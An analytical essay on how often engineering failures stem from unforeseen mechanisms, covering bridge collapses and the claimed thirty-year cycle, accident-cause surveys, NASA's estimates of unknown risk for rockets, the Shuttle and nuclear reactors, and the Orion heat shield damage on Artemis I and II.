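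Cast iron is weak when pulled and strong when squeezed. A loaded girder is pulled along its bottom edge and squeezed along its top, so designers made the bottom flange much larger than the top one, in a ratio of 16 to 3. This suited the strength of the metal but left a slender strip of iron in compression, and a slender strip can bow sideways long before it crushes. For a simple column of length L, the force that makes it buckle is

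P = π²EI / L²,

where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. A column three times as long buckles at a ninth of the force.

Suppose the top flange of a 30-foot girder could take five times as much compression before buckling as it carries when the bottom flange breaks. The designer can safely ignore buckling. In a 95-foot girder with the same cross-section, the flange buckles at about a tenth of the force, which is only half the compression needed to break the girder. A calculation of breaking strength would not show this change. The real girders were more complicated, because the rest of the girder partly braced the flange. But the ties, which were meant to strengthen the girders, made buckling more likely because they pulled off-centre and added compression.

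UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* adds that the bridge had a safety factor of only 1.5. In May 1847 workers spread five inches of ballast on the deck, partly to protect the timber from locomotive sparks. The bridge gave way under the next train to cross, and five people died.

Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University, discusses the Dee bridge in American Scientist (2004). The government inspector who passed the bridge had disliked this kind of trussing, but he virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges were standing. Mathematicians had already described how columns buckle in the previous century, so the case belongs at degree 2 or 3.

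Tacoma Narrows fits the pattern just as well. So do the welded ships, though a change of method exposed their weakness more than a change of size did. The Tay Bridge fits less well, because none of its spans was longer than those engineers had built before, and because its designer underestimated a known danger (degree 4), assuming a wind force barely a fifth of what may have struck it. At Quebec, parts in compression buckled, and the official inquiry also found that the work was disorganised and that its chief consultant was absent from the site.

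Sibly and Walker's finding explains how a long run of success can hide a danger. They chose these failures because they fit that pattern, so dividing five by 143 wouldn't give the share of accidents that happen this way.

### The thirty-year cycle

The gaps between the five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker offered this roughly 30-year spacing as a point for discussion rather than a serious observation, and suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. Petroski then used the idea to make forecasts.

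If the five events had been chosen in advance, chance would be a poor explanation. Suppose that the first and last dates are fixed, 123 years apart, and that the three in between fall at random. The probability that every gap is at least 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,400.

But nobody chose them in advance. For his doctoral thesis, Sibly deliberately looked for failures caused by extending old methods to new situations, and picked four types of bridge that had ended in dramatic collapses. He mentioned the 1970 failures only in his closing remarks. Anyone with a long list of collapses to choose from can find regular gaps fairly easily. Suppose that 40 notable collapses had happened at random over those 123 years. Starting in 1847, the chance of finding another collapse 28 to 33 years later is about 86%, and the chance of doing so four times in a row is about 54%.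 With 20 collapses, the chance of finding four in a row is about 15%.

Other bridge failures were also candidates. The Wheeling suspension bridge fell in a storm in 1854, seven years after the Dee. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, after a small flaw in a new kind of high-strength steel bar had grown for four decades. That collapse could have fit the 1970 date about as well as the box girder failures did. A strict definition of the pattern might exclude both bridges, but nobody wrote one down before looking at the dates.

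The generational explanation is also incomplete, because engineers retire every year, not all at once every 30 years. A big collapse might start each cycle by leading engineers to adopt a new type of bridge, which then takes a few decades to reach its limits. Something like this happened after the Tay disaster, when engineers turned to massive cantilevers, and again after the Quebec collapse, when they preferred suspension bridges for the longest spans. This is plausible, but four intervals between collapses are too few to test it.

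Petroski's first forecast is a better test. In 1993 he suggested that a major failure might come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running directly to the towers. None collapsed, and he later pointed instead to two footbridges, the Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed soon after opening in 1999 and 2000 because they swayed.

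The footbridges do show a neglected effect becoming dominant. People push slightly sideways with each step, but designers had allowed only for the downward push. When the deck moved a little, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The Paris engineers had even tested their bridge with 150 people dancing on it. Crowds had already made larger bridges sway, in Auckland in 1975 and on the Golden Gate in 1987, but designers considered these cases oddities.

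But the forecast was of a dramatic failure, and neither footbridge fell. The definition of a hit shifted again after the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007. In an interview for Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, Petroski said that 2007 might still be in range. Brady reports that Petroski later excluded the collapse because it was caused by undersized connecting plates and not a new type of behaviour. The forecast is very hard to prove wrong if a swaying footbridge can count as a hit and a collapse can be included or excluded after its cause is known.

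Petroski's next predicted failure date is about 2030, and cable-stayed bridges are again his main candidate. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, he notes that engineers first meant them for spans of up to 1,200 feet but were designing spans of nearly 3,000 feet by the 1990s. Their cables have vibrated unexpectedly, often in rain, and owners have added dampers without fully understanding the cause. This resembles the years before the Tacoma Narrows collapse closely enough to justify more research on the cables, regardless of the predicted date. A collapse in 2030 would support the cycle only if Petroski's followers had said beforehand which failures count and how many years early or late they may be.

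## What surveys of accident causes say about the share

Engineers remember the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the Comet partly because the failures surprised them, so a list of famous disasters can't show how often new technologies fail in unforeseen ways. Three of the seven main cases in the earlier sections (43%) were unforeseen in the broad sense: Tacoma Narrows, the welded ships and Windscale. But if only 5% of all failures involved a mechanism the designers had not recognised, and textbooks were ten times as likely to describe one of those as any other failure, about a third of the textbook cases would still involve an unrecognised mechanism.

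A better method is to count every accident of some type over some period, including the uninteresting ones. Several people have done this for bridges, buildings and chemical plants. Most recorded who made a mistake, or at what stage of the work, and few asked whether anybody had known about the failure mechanism beforehand.

### Metal bridges before and after 1900

The highest share comes from Imam and Chryssanthopoulos's 2012 review of metal bridge failures, which they found in the literature and on the web. Citing their review, Proske reports in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (2023) that lack of knowledge caused more than half of the collapses before 1900 and almost none today. The share caused by natural hazards, such as floods, rose from 5% to 30%.

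Natural hazards such as floods now cause a larger share of bridge collapses, but the risk they pose to each bridge seems to have hardly changed. Proske also estimates that the frequency of bridge collapses falls by a factor of about 4.7 per century, so a stock of bridges that once suffered 100 collapses would suffer about 21 a century later. Natural hazards would have caused 5 of the 100 and about 6 of the 21. Collapses from lack of knowledge would have dropped from at least 50 to almost none, which is nearly two thirds of the total decline. The calculation is rough because Proske's factor is an extrapolation and covers bridges of every material.

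It is hard to know how reliable the figure for the early bridges is, because Proske gives percentages without counts. If the review covered only 20 collapses from before 1900, with 11 attributed to lack of knowledge, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. A literature search also finds only the collapses that engineers chose to write about, which are more likely to be puzzling.

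"Lack of knowledge" is also a loose category. Other compilers have put both Tacoma Narrows and the welded bridge at Hasselt under "limited knowledge", although specialists had already described the mechanisms behind both. If Imam and Chryssanthopoulos used the term the same way, their figure is the broad share, which includes failures from mechanisms that specialists had already described, and the strict share could be much lower.

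### American railroad bridges

American railroads offer a check on the early period because engineers tried to list bridge failures as they happened. According to Aldrich's *Engineering Success and Disaster*, Thomas Appleton and later Charles Stowell, the bridge engineer for New York State, compiled these lists from the train accidents that the *Railroad Gazette* reported from 1873 onwards. Using Stowell's figures for 1888 and 1889, and an estimate from the time of the number of bridges longer than 20 feet, Aldrich calculates that one iron bridge in 4,445 failed each year, and one wooden bridge in 726.

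Those rates imply about 26 failures a year. Bridge Owners' Forum's *Bridge Collapse Database* lists 360 collapses worldwide, from before 1900 to the present. American railroads alone would have had that many in about 14 years. A literature search for nineteenth-century collapses will therefore find only a small and probably unusual fraction of them.

Engineers of the time used the term "square fall" for a bridge that collapsed because it was too weak to carry a train. Aldrich finds that square falls were comparatively rare, even among wooden bridges, which suggests that ignorance of how bridges fail was not the main problem. The most common cause of failure was a knock-down, in which a train left the rails on a bridge and broke part of the structure. Fires, floods and careless repairs destroyed others.

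Most square falls also had familiar causes. Timber rotted, and trains got heavier. A locomotive on the Baltimore & Ohio weighed about 10.5 tons in 1835 and up to 80 tons in the 1890s, but many companies built bridges only slightly stronger than current traffic required. They did this partly to save money. Albert Robinson, a railroad engineer, calculated that at 5% interest, building short bridges in 1882 for the trains of 1897 would have cost less than reinforcing them later. Aldrich points out that at 8% most of the heavier bridges would not have paid off.

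Bad design caused the worst square fall. On 29 December 1876, an iron bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, dropped a train about 65 feet, and 89 people died. Amasa Stone, the railroad's president, had designed it himself. Investigators found that the top chord, the upper edge of the truss, was only 1.6 times as strong as its load required, when good practice called for at least five times. The bridge engineer Theodore Cooper wrote that "its failure has taught us nothing that we did not know before". (Cooper was later the chief consultant on the Quebec Bridge.)

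The knock-downs resulted from a construction method that made American bridges cheap and quick to build. Builders joined the main parts with pins, so factories could make standard parts and a crew could put up a 160-foot span in eight and a half hours, while a riveted British span took 10 to 12 days. But a pin-connected truss depends on every part, and it can collapse if a train knocks out a single post. In April 1887 one collapsed on the Baltimore & Ohio after a locomotive threw a cow into the truss. Riveted bridges on the New York Central had lost several posts and braces in derailments and stayed up. Appleton explained this in 1878, and Stowell began publishing figures to prove it in 1885, but most engineers kept defending the pins.

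Some of the failures in Aldrich's history may have involved mechanisms that nobody recognised. Before the 1870s, engineers knew little about how wind affects structures or how full-size parts behave under load. They gradually absorbed the German engineer August Wöhler's experiments on metal fatigue, but only in the 1880s. An investigator in 1860 who found a broken iron rod might have blamed overloading when the real cause was a fatigue crack, much as boiler investigators must have missed caustic embrittlement. Such misdiagnoses could affect only the square falls, and most failures were of other kinds.

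The railroad record suggests that "more than half" is too high for ordinary bridges of the period, at least in the United States. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Imam and Chryssanthopoulos looked at metal bridges in general and probably found mainly the notable collapses. But the railroad record, which engineers kept at the time, is the better guide to how often early bridges failed for reasons their designers had not recognised.

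### Nine accidents under different definitions

Nine of the many accidents Aldrich describes show how much the share depends on definitions. The grades below use the five-step scale, from 1 (unknown to science) to 5 (known but not acted on).

| Accident | What happened | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Erie Railroad, 1850 | The design put too much stress on the iron | 2 |
| Ashtabula, Ohio, 1876 | The top chord was far too weak | 2 |
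| Tariffville, Connecticut, 1878 | The timber had rotted, and some parts were too thin | 5 |
| Brattleboro, Vermont, 1886 | Trains had become too heavy for the bridge | 4 |
| Woodstock bridge, Vermont, 1887 | Derailed cars fell over the edge | 5 |
| Baltimore & Ohio, 1887 | A locomotive threw a cow into the truss | 5 |
| Chatsworth, Illinois, 1887 | Fire had weakened a small wooden bridge | 5 |
| Chester, Massachusetts, 1893 | Repairers left a plate off while they had lunch | 5 |
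| Eden, Colorado, 1904 | A flood and its debris broke a weak trestle | 4 |

None of the nine accidents is at degree 1, so the share of unforeseen mechanisms in the strict sense is zero. In the broad sense, it is two in nine, or 22%. The NASA analysts' category of unknown or underappreciated risk also includes the two accidents at degree 4, which raises the share to 44%.

Several of these grades are debatable. Three years before the Erie bridge collapsed, the engineer Squire Whipple pointed out that its iron was carrying roughly twice the accepted stress. The case is graded degree 2 on the assumption that the bridge's designer didn't know this. If he knew and ignored it, the case is degree 5 and the broad share falls to 11%.

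Other coding choices raise the broad share. Mansfield Merriman, who investigated Tariffville, could not tell whether rot or undersized parts had brought the bridge down. If a coder who can enter only one cause picks the undersized parts, Tariffville moves to degree 2 and the broad share rises to 33%. Mathias Forney, editor of the *Railroad Gazette*, remarked that American engineers apparently expected that no train would ever derail on a bridge. A coder who took him literally could put Woodstock at degree 3, and perhaps the Baltimore & Ohio bridge too. All three changes together raise the broad share to 56% but leave the strict share at zero.

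The share also depends on which accidents count as bridge failures. Forney reviewed six failures of iron bridges built by reputable firms and found that three had been overloaded and trains had knocked down the other three. He concluded that no iron bridge by a leading engineer had ever given way, since he did not count a bridge knocked down by a train as having failed. Cooper likewise called such accidents failures of management. Stowell replied that this must be little comfort to the maimed survivors. But even Stowell left the Woodstock accident out of his statistics, because the bridge stood until the wreckage set it on fire.

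The same problem arises on a larger scale with floods. Charles Folsom, a Boston engineer, clipped newspapers for two years and collected reports of 80 railroad bridges and 125 culverts that had washed out. Appleton and Stowell left out washouts that involved no train. Including them would have reduced the share of every other cause, even though engineers' knowledge would have been the same.

Aldrich chose these nine accidents to illustrate his history, so they are not a random sample. The sample is also small. Even if a quarter of all bridge failures had mechanisms unknown to science, about 8% of random samples of nine would include no such failure.

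### Building failures in the twentieth century

Later surveys of buildings are mostly consistent with the railroad record. In 1976 the Swiss researchers Matousek and Schneider published a study of 800 structural failures from insurers' files. They concluded that effective control could have prevented many of the failures, according to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse. This is indirect evidence that the mechanisms behind those failures were known, because a checker can catch an error only if somebody knows it is an error. It provides little evidence about the failures that checking would not have prevented.

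The Bragg report, a British inquiry of the 1970s into falsework (the temporary supports that hold up a structure during construction), found that hardly any failure resulted from a problem beyond the technology of the day (quoted in Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023, *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*). But falsework is about as old as arches, so one would expect few unforeseen failure mechanisms.

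*Analysis of Events in Recent Structural Failures*, a 1985 survey in which more than a third of the cases were bridges, is a partial exception. It identified external events, such as vehicles and ships hitting bridges, and faults in construction and design as the main sources of failure, but attributed a significant number of failures to lack of knowledge. As with the metal bridges, "lack of knowledge" could mean either a gap in the science or a gap in one designer's education.

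Even when surveyors classify causes carefully, their results depend on where they get their cases. Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch databases of failures, drawn from newspapers, arbitration awards and confidential reports. The newspaper and arbitration cases date from before 1990 to 2009, and the confidential reports date from 2000 to 2011.

| | Newspaper articles | Confidential reports | Arbitration awards |
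|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
| Main cause arose in design | 15% | 61% | 26% |
| Main cause arose in construction | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Type of error unknown | 128 cases | none listed | 15 cases |

Design looks four times as important in the confidential reports as in the newspapers. Structural engineers and local building inspectors sent in most of those reports, often after finding a mistake on a drawing before it did any damage. Journalists generally hear about a building only when something falls down, and may never learn why. The three databases together hold 741 cases, while the Dutch building industry makes an estimated 20,000 mistakes a year.

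None of the three has a category for mechanisms that nobody knew about. In the newspaper database, such a failure would probably be among the 128 unknowns or under "force majeure and other", which covers 17% of the classified cases. The Dutch Safety Board's report on one well-known case suggests that familiar causes are usual. After the roof of a football stadium in Enschede collapsed during construction in 2011, killing two people, the board doubted whether the industry was learning from its failures, because the causes repeated those of earlier ones.

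### Chemical reactions and the published literature

The best direct measurement comes from the chemical industry. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003) covers 167 serious U.S. accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. The board's staff spent nearly six months searching more than 40 sources for cases, and recorded for each case whether the open literature contained knowledge of the reaction.

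The literature already covered the reaction in more than 90% of the 167 accidents, so at most 16 can have involved a reaction that was missing from it. This puts the strict share below 10%. Some of those reactions may not have been new to science either, since a company could have known about a reaction and never published it.

The broad share was probably much higher, because a plant designer can fail to consider a hazard that is already in the literature. About 60% of the accidents involved chemicals that the National Fire Protection Association either had not rated for instability or had rated 0, meaning that they are normally stable even in a fire. These ratings describe each chemical on its own, but 36% of the accidents involved incompatible chemicals coming into contact, a danger that a designer who looked up each ingredient separately could easily have missed. More than half of the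 accidents also involved chemicals that federal process safety rules did not cover.

The investigators had information on causes for only about a fifth of the accidents, about 33 cases. More than 60% of these involved poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards. If that usually meant nobody at the plant had recognised the reaction as a threat, the broad share could be above half. But some plants may have identified the reaction and underestimated it, and companies whose accidents led to a full investigation may not be typical.

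The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's list of accidents left out laboratories, explosives makers and military sites, where people are more likely to work with unfamiliar chemistry. The Board also warned that the list was incomplete and unsuitable for calculating accident rates. The 90% figure is more robust than a rate would be, because a share can be estimated from a reasonably typical sample of accidents, not just a complete one.

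### Blame and hindsight

Many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error, and Blockley found it responsible for most of the accidents he scored. Ren and colleagues object that investigators in the construction industry mostly stop once they have found an error, without asking why the decision made sense to the person at the time. Clients, insurers and courts want to know who should pay, and they can settle that with a finding of "design error" whether the designer forgot a textbook formula or met an effect that no textbook described.

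The Ashtabula bridge collapse was plainly the result of human error, and its mechanism was also unforeseen in the broad sense if Stone did not understand how weak his top chord was. A survey that allows only one cause per accident cannot record both the error and the unforeseen mechanism.

Hindsight can raise or lower the numbers. The Chemical Safety Board's staff searched the literature for each reaction after the accident, when they knew exactly which reaction to look for. They could have counted a paper as prior knowledge even if it appeared after the plant had been designed, or even because of the accident. This would make the strict share look smaller than it was.

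A famous collapse can produce the opposite error. Engineers write most of the literature on its mechanism after the accident, so a later coder concludes that nobody knew about the mechanism before. Tacoma Narrows is an obvious candidate, since people who have read about its flutter are much less likely to have read about the earlier case of the Chain Pier at Brighton. Imam and Chryssanthopoulos may have often met this problem with bridges from before 1900.

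Accidents without a known cause add further uncertainty. Marten could not explain 397 of his 1,046 boiler explosions, or 38%. The broad share for boilers, which counts every collapsed tube among the explosions he could explain, would be 49% if all the unexplained explosions had unforeseen mechanisms and 11% if none did. The true share is probably much closer to 11%, because Marten attributed many of the gaps to poor records.

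### Old technologies in the surveys

Most surveys contain few first-generation designs. An American study of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000 is typical. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* reports that there were 503 failures and that the bridges had stood for an average of 52.5 years. By that age, use has usually exposed a design's weaknesses. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* attributes almost 53% of the failures to floods and scour (moving water washing away the soil around a bridge's foundations) and another 20% to collisions and overloading.

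A low share in such a survey says little about new designs. Suppose that unforeseen mechanisms cause half of the failures of first-generation designs and 2% of the failures of later ones, and that one failure in twenty involves a first-generation design. The survey's overall share would be

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.4%.

An analyst who applied this 4.4% to a new technology would be wrong by a factor of more than ten. This objection applies to the Bragg report and the chemical accidents. It applies less to the railroad bridges and Marten's boilers, because many of them were early examples of their kind. The broad share is well below half in both of these records unless one makes generous assumptions about the doubtful cases.

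Early aircraft would also be a useful test, but any single type gives a very small sample. The first Comets had three in-flight break-ups. Moving cabin fatigue from degree 4 to degree 3 would raise the broad share among them from zero to 33%, or to 67% if the crash off Naples is also counted as cabin fatigue.

Classifying accidents by industry also hides new designs within old technologies. Proske recounts that French engineers enthusiastically took up cable bridges from 1830 and built more than 200 within a few years. The enthusiasm ended when the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed in 1850, killing over 200 people. A survey that treats all bridges as one technology would record this as a single failure in a technology that Proske estimates to be 6,000 years old, although cable bridges had been popular for only 20 years.

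## How far early failure rates exceeded risk estimates

Besides surveying accident causes, one can estimate the share of early failures that had unforeseen causes by comparing how often a new machine failed with how often analysts expected it to fail from known faults. The excess must come from causes that the analysts had missed or had rated too low. Benjamin and colleagues made this comparison for rockets, the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors because NASA wanted to know how much safety margin a new spacecraft needs.

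### Converting K to a share

The risk ratio K is P_total / P_known, the total risk at first use over the known and correctly rated part. The unknown or underappreciated share of the total is therefore

(P_total − P_known) / P_total = 1 − 1/K.

Suppose a new rocket has a 20% chance of failing, and known faults account for 5 percentage points of that. The total risk is then 4 times the risk from known faults (K = 4), and unforeseen faults account for 75% of the total. An error in K changes this share most when K is small. Doubling K from 1 to 2 raises the share from zero to 50%, but doubling K from 5 to 10 raises the share only from 80% to 90%.

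Because this share covers degrees 1 to 4 of the five-step scale, it will usually be higher than the strict or the broad one.

### Early rocket launches

Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times. Across the first five flights of each, 21 of 75 launches failed (28%). The failure rate over all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems was 6.8%.

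This fourfold difference overstates how much a typical rocket improved. Soyuz and Molniya, two closely related Soviet rockets, made 1,573 of the launches, so their fairly good record dominates the long-run average. Weighting each system equally and excluding its first five launches gives a later failure rate of about 9%, which makes the drop roughly threefold.

The drop also differs from K because engineers reduced known risks as well. To separate the two, Benjamin and his co-authors looked at how quickly the failure rates fell. At first the rates halved about every 40 launches, which the analysts attributed to a policy of fixing each new fault as soon as it appeared. The rates then fell much more slowly, which the analysts treated as the reduction of known risks. For Soyuz and Molniya, their curve for all risks starts at a 72% chance of failure and their curve for known risks starts at 7.3%,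 so K is about 10.

K was about 3 for the American Atlas rocket, which had its first ten failures within 19 launches, and about 1 for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so engineers had already encountered most of the unexpected problems before Delta flew.

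Benjamin and colleagues link the differences partly to haste. The Soviet Union developed its rockets under extreme time pressure, and the United States developed Atlas under moderately strong pressure. This explanation is plausible, but Soyuz and Atlas were also new, and three rockets are too few to show whether haste or newness mattered more.

### Re-running the Shuttle's risk model

The Shuttle had two fatal accidents. *Challenger* was lost first, and *Columbia* broke up during re-entry in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing. Two accidents were too few for a curve of failure rates, so the analysts used a risk model instead.

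1. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, took NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment of the Shuttle, which drew on 30 years of flights, and applied it to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. With this hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on the first flight was about 1 in 12.
2. Benjamin then worked out what the same model would have shown if neither accident had happened. He took the two scenarios that the accidents had revealed, a failure of a booster rocket and a strike by debris during ascent, and gave them the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned them for the improved Shuttle. The risk on the first flight came down to about 1 in 42.
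3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a K of about 3.5 for the first flight. Just before the 25th flight, the last for *Challenger*, K was about 5. Before the 87th it was about 3.

The K of 5 compares the hindsight figure with a detailed assessment that nobody had made in 1986. The estimates that people did make varied widely, so how far the risk exceeded the estimate depends on which one is used. In 1982 one contractor relied on engineering judgment and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another contractor used more failure data and got about 1 in 35. The hindsight figure for the first flight is between 80 and 800 times the 1982 estimate and about three times the 1983 one.

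The hindsight figure may also be somewhat too high. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the Shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. It did complete them safely, though that could have been luck.

Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell during those early flights. It dropped by about 40% with the redesign after *Challenger* and by about 35% with the changes after *Columbia*. It also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive, and far more debris began to hit the orbiter.

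These steps poorly match the curve that Benjamin and his co-authors fitted to both the Shuttle and the rockets, in which risk halves smoothly every 40 flights. The early rockets failed so often that engineers were constantly finding new faults. The Shuttle's successful flights reduced its risk much less, because NASA corrected the main dangers only after they had killed a crew.

### Core melts in nuclear reactors

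In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern probabilistic risk assessment. It predicted that an American commercial reactor would have a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

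The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues therefore put K between 4 and 10, which gives a share of 75% to 90%. The top of that range is doubtful because measuring over a period that ends soon after an accident gives a high rate.

If the prediction had been right, 0.75 accidents would have been expected in 15,080 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The prediction was therefore probably too low, but by how much depends on debatable choices about how to count accidents. Benjamin and his co-authors count Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it, though they say it involved three core melts. Counting all three would raise K to 6.6. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose design the American study had not assessed, would lower it to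 2.7.

They also sort the accidents by cause, which provides a rough check. They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room had inadequate instruments, a problem the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Unforeseen causes therefore account for two of the three accidents, or 67%, which is equivalent to a K of 3.

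As this classification shows, the NASA category can include dangers that engineers already knew about. Soviet engineers had measured the fault in Chernobyl's control rods, but it was missing from the risk analysis.

### How much the shares can support

The table converts each K to a share.

| System | K | Share of risk unknown or underappreciated |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | about 10 | 90% |
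| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | 75% to 90% |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | about 6 | 83% |
| Space Shuttle before *Challenger*'s last flight | about 5 | 80% |
| Atlas | about 3 | 67% |
| US Army equipment | about 3 | 67% |
| Delta | about 1 | 0% |

In general studies of how machines become more reliable, early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for hydro-mechanical devices and up to six times for Army equipment. Benjamin and his co-authors assumed that better technology explained a factor of two, as it roughly did for the Shuttle's known risks, and called the remaining factor K. The factor of two is a guess for anything other than the Shuttle.

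Benjamin and colleagues conclude that in a complex system with little operating experience, unknown and underappreciated risks are typically four times as large as known ones. Total risk is then five times known risk (K = 5), and 80% of it is unknown or underappreciated. NASA (2014) included guidance on such margins in its *System Safety Handbook*. For example, if NASA will tolerate a total risk of 1 in 100 on a first flight and expects K to be 5, the designers have to show that the known risk is no more than 1 in 500.

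Using a ratio in this way assumes that work on known risks also reduces the others. The analysts cite the scans that crews began making in orbit after *Columbia* to check the Shuttle for foam damage, which could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They acknowledge that a repair aimed at one event would not have this wider benefit.

The weakest step is the assumption that newly discovered causes explain most of the early improvement. A new rocket can also fail because its workers are inexperienced, or because engineers launched it with parts they knew were weak and planned to improve. Atlas had an initial failure rate of 53%. With a K of 3, known causes account for about 18 percentage points of that rate. If half of the other 35 points also came from known causes, K falls to 1.5 and the share of failures due to newly discovered causes falls from 67% to 33%.

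The samples are also small. Ten failures in 19 launches are consistent with a true failure rate from about 30% to 75%, so Atlas's K could be between about 1.7 and 4.2 from this uncertainty alone. The analysts note that other methods give early failure rates well above and well below theirs.

Delta's K is especially uncertain. They measured failure rates over stretches of ten failures, which would have taken Delta nearly 200 launches at its long-run failure rate of about 5%. An average over that many launches would hide a short early period of frequent failures. Their guidelines for safety margins imply a K of about 2 for Delta instead of 1, which raises its share from zero to 50%.

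The Shuttle figure for K could also be too low. Benjamin removed from the model only what the two accidents had taught NASA. Any danger that never caused an accident and that nobody has found since is missing from both the total risk and the known risk.

Even with all these corrections, the shares would not measure how often engineers met a mechanism unknown to science. Benjamin and colleagues describe the risks behind both Shuttle losses as underappreciated, not unknown. Before the *Challenger* accident, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster's joints could fail in the cold, and before the *Columbia* accident they knew that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both risks because they were overconfident after earlier successes and relied on poorly tested models of the damage.

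The five-step scale is applied as of the date of design, and on that basis the O-rings are harder to classify. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that they had a long history of erosion that the original design had not anticipated. That could put the mechanism at degree 3, which counts as unforeseen in the broad sense, but hardly at degree 1. A Shuttle share of 80% is compatible with a strict share of zero.

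### The damage to Orion's heat shield

In December 2022, NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with unexpected damage to its heat shield. The shield is made of Avcoat, a material that carries heat away as it chars and wears off during re-entry. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), charred material had cracked and broken off in more than 100 places. The cabin stayed cool, but the auditors warned that a repeat could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. The debris could, for instance, have disabled a parachute.

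The Apollo capsules held the heat shield material Avcoat in a honeycomb of 36,000 small cells, while Orion uses fewer than 200 large blocks of a slightly different recipe, according to Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry*. The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* reports that an earlier Orion shield performed well on a test flight in 2014 and that NASA then changed the design substantially. Delta's designers, by contrast, had replaced parts that failed on Thor.

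In the spring of 2024, senior NASA leaders still thought they might never find a definite cause. Later that year, NASA announced that it had found one.

1. Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and then came back in. This "skip" let it fly further before landing.
2. Between the dips the heating eased, but heat that had built up inside the Avcoat went on producing gas.
3. The porous char that normally lets this gas escape formed more slowly under the gentler heating.
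4. The trapped gas built up pressure until it cracked the outer layer, and pieces broke away.

Before the flight, NASA had tested for the skip on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than Orion met. At those rates the porous char formed properly and the gas escaped, so the tests did not reveal the problem, even though harsher conditions usually make a test safer to rely on.

The evidence for the explanation is strong. Some patches of the Artemis I shield were porous from the start, and these neither cracked nor lost char. Engineers also reproduced the cracking on the ground after improving the test equipment. Independent reviewers agreed with their findings.

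Degree 3 fits this mechanism best. The engineers knew that Avcoat produces gas as it chars, but they expected the gas to escape, so the damage was unforeseen in the broad sense. It would not count in a tally of first-generation disasters because it happened on a test flight and hurt nobody.

On the same flight, three of the four bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module melted more than expected because the model used to predict their heating contained a discrepancy. Breakers in the power system also opened 24 times without a command. Ground tests had given NASA no reason to expect this, and investigators blamed radiation.

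On the launch tower, sound at 6 to 8 hertz forced open electrical cabinet doors. NASA's acoustic tests had concentrated on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20. The blast also tore off the tower's lift doors. People had called them blast doors, but they were fibreglass doors for keeping out the wind. Repairs to the launch site cost more than $26 million, about five times what NASA had set aside.

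### What Artemis II showed

NASA decided to fly astronauts on Artemis II with the same kind of heat shield but change the route home. A shorter path through the atmosphere would reduce the time the Avcoat spent in the temperature range that had caused the cracking. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, told National Geographic for *Artemis II's last test* that some char loss was still possible, though less than before. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, called the decision "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*.

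Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down safely on 10 April with its crew of four. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that char loss from the heat shield was much smaller than on Artemis I and consistent with ground tests since that flight. The full examination found nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA attributes a tenfold reduction in cracking and char loss to the shorter reentry path.

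Engineers changed one condition and got roughly the effect they had predicted, which is good evidence that NASA had found the right mechanism. The safe landing is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the flight was, because a crew with a one-in-ten chance of dying from a heat shield failure would still come home safely nine times out of ten. Camarda could have been right about the odds, though the small amount of damage makes that less likely.

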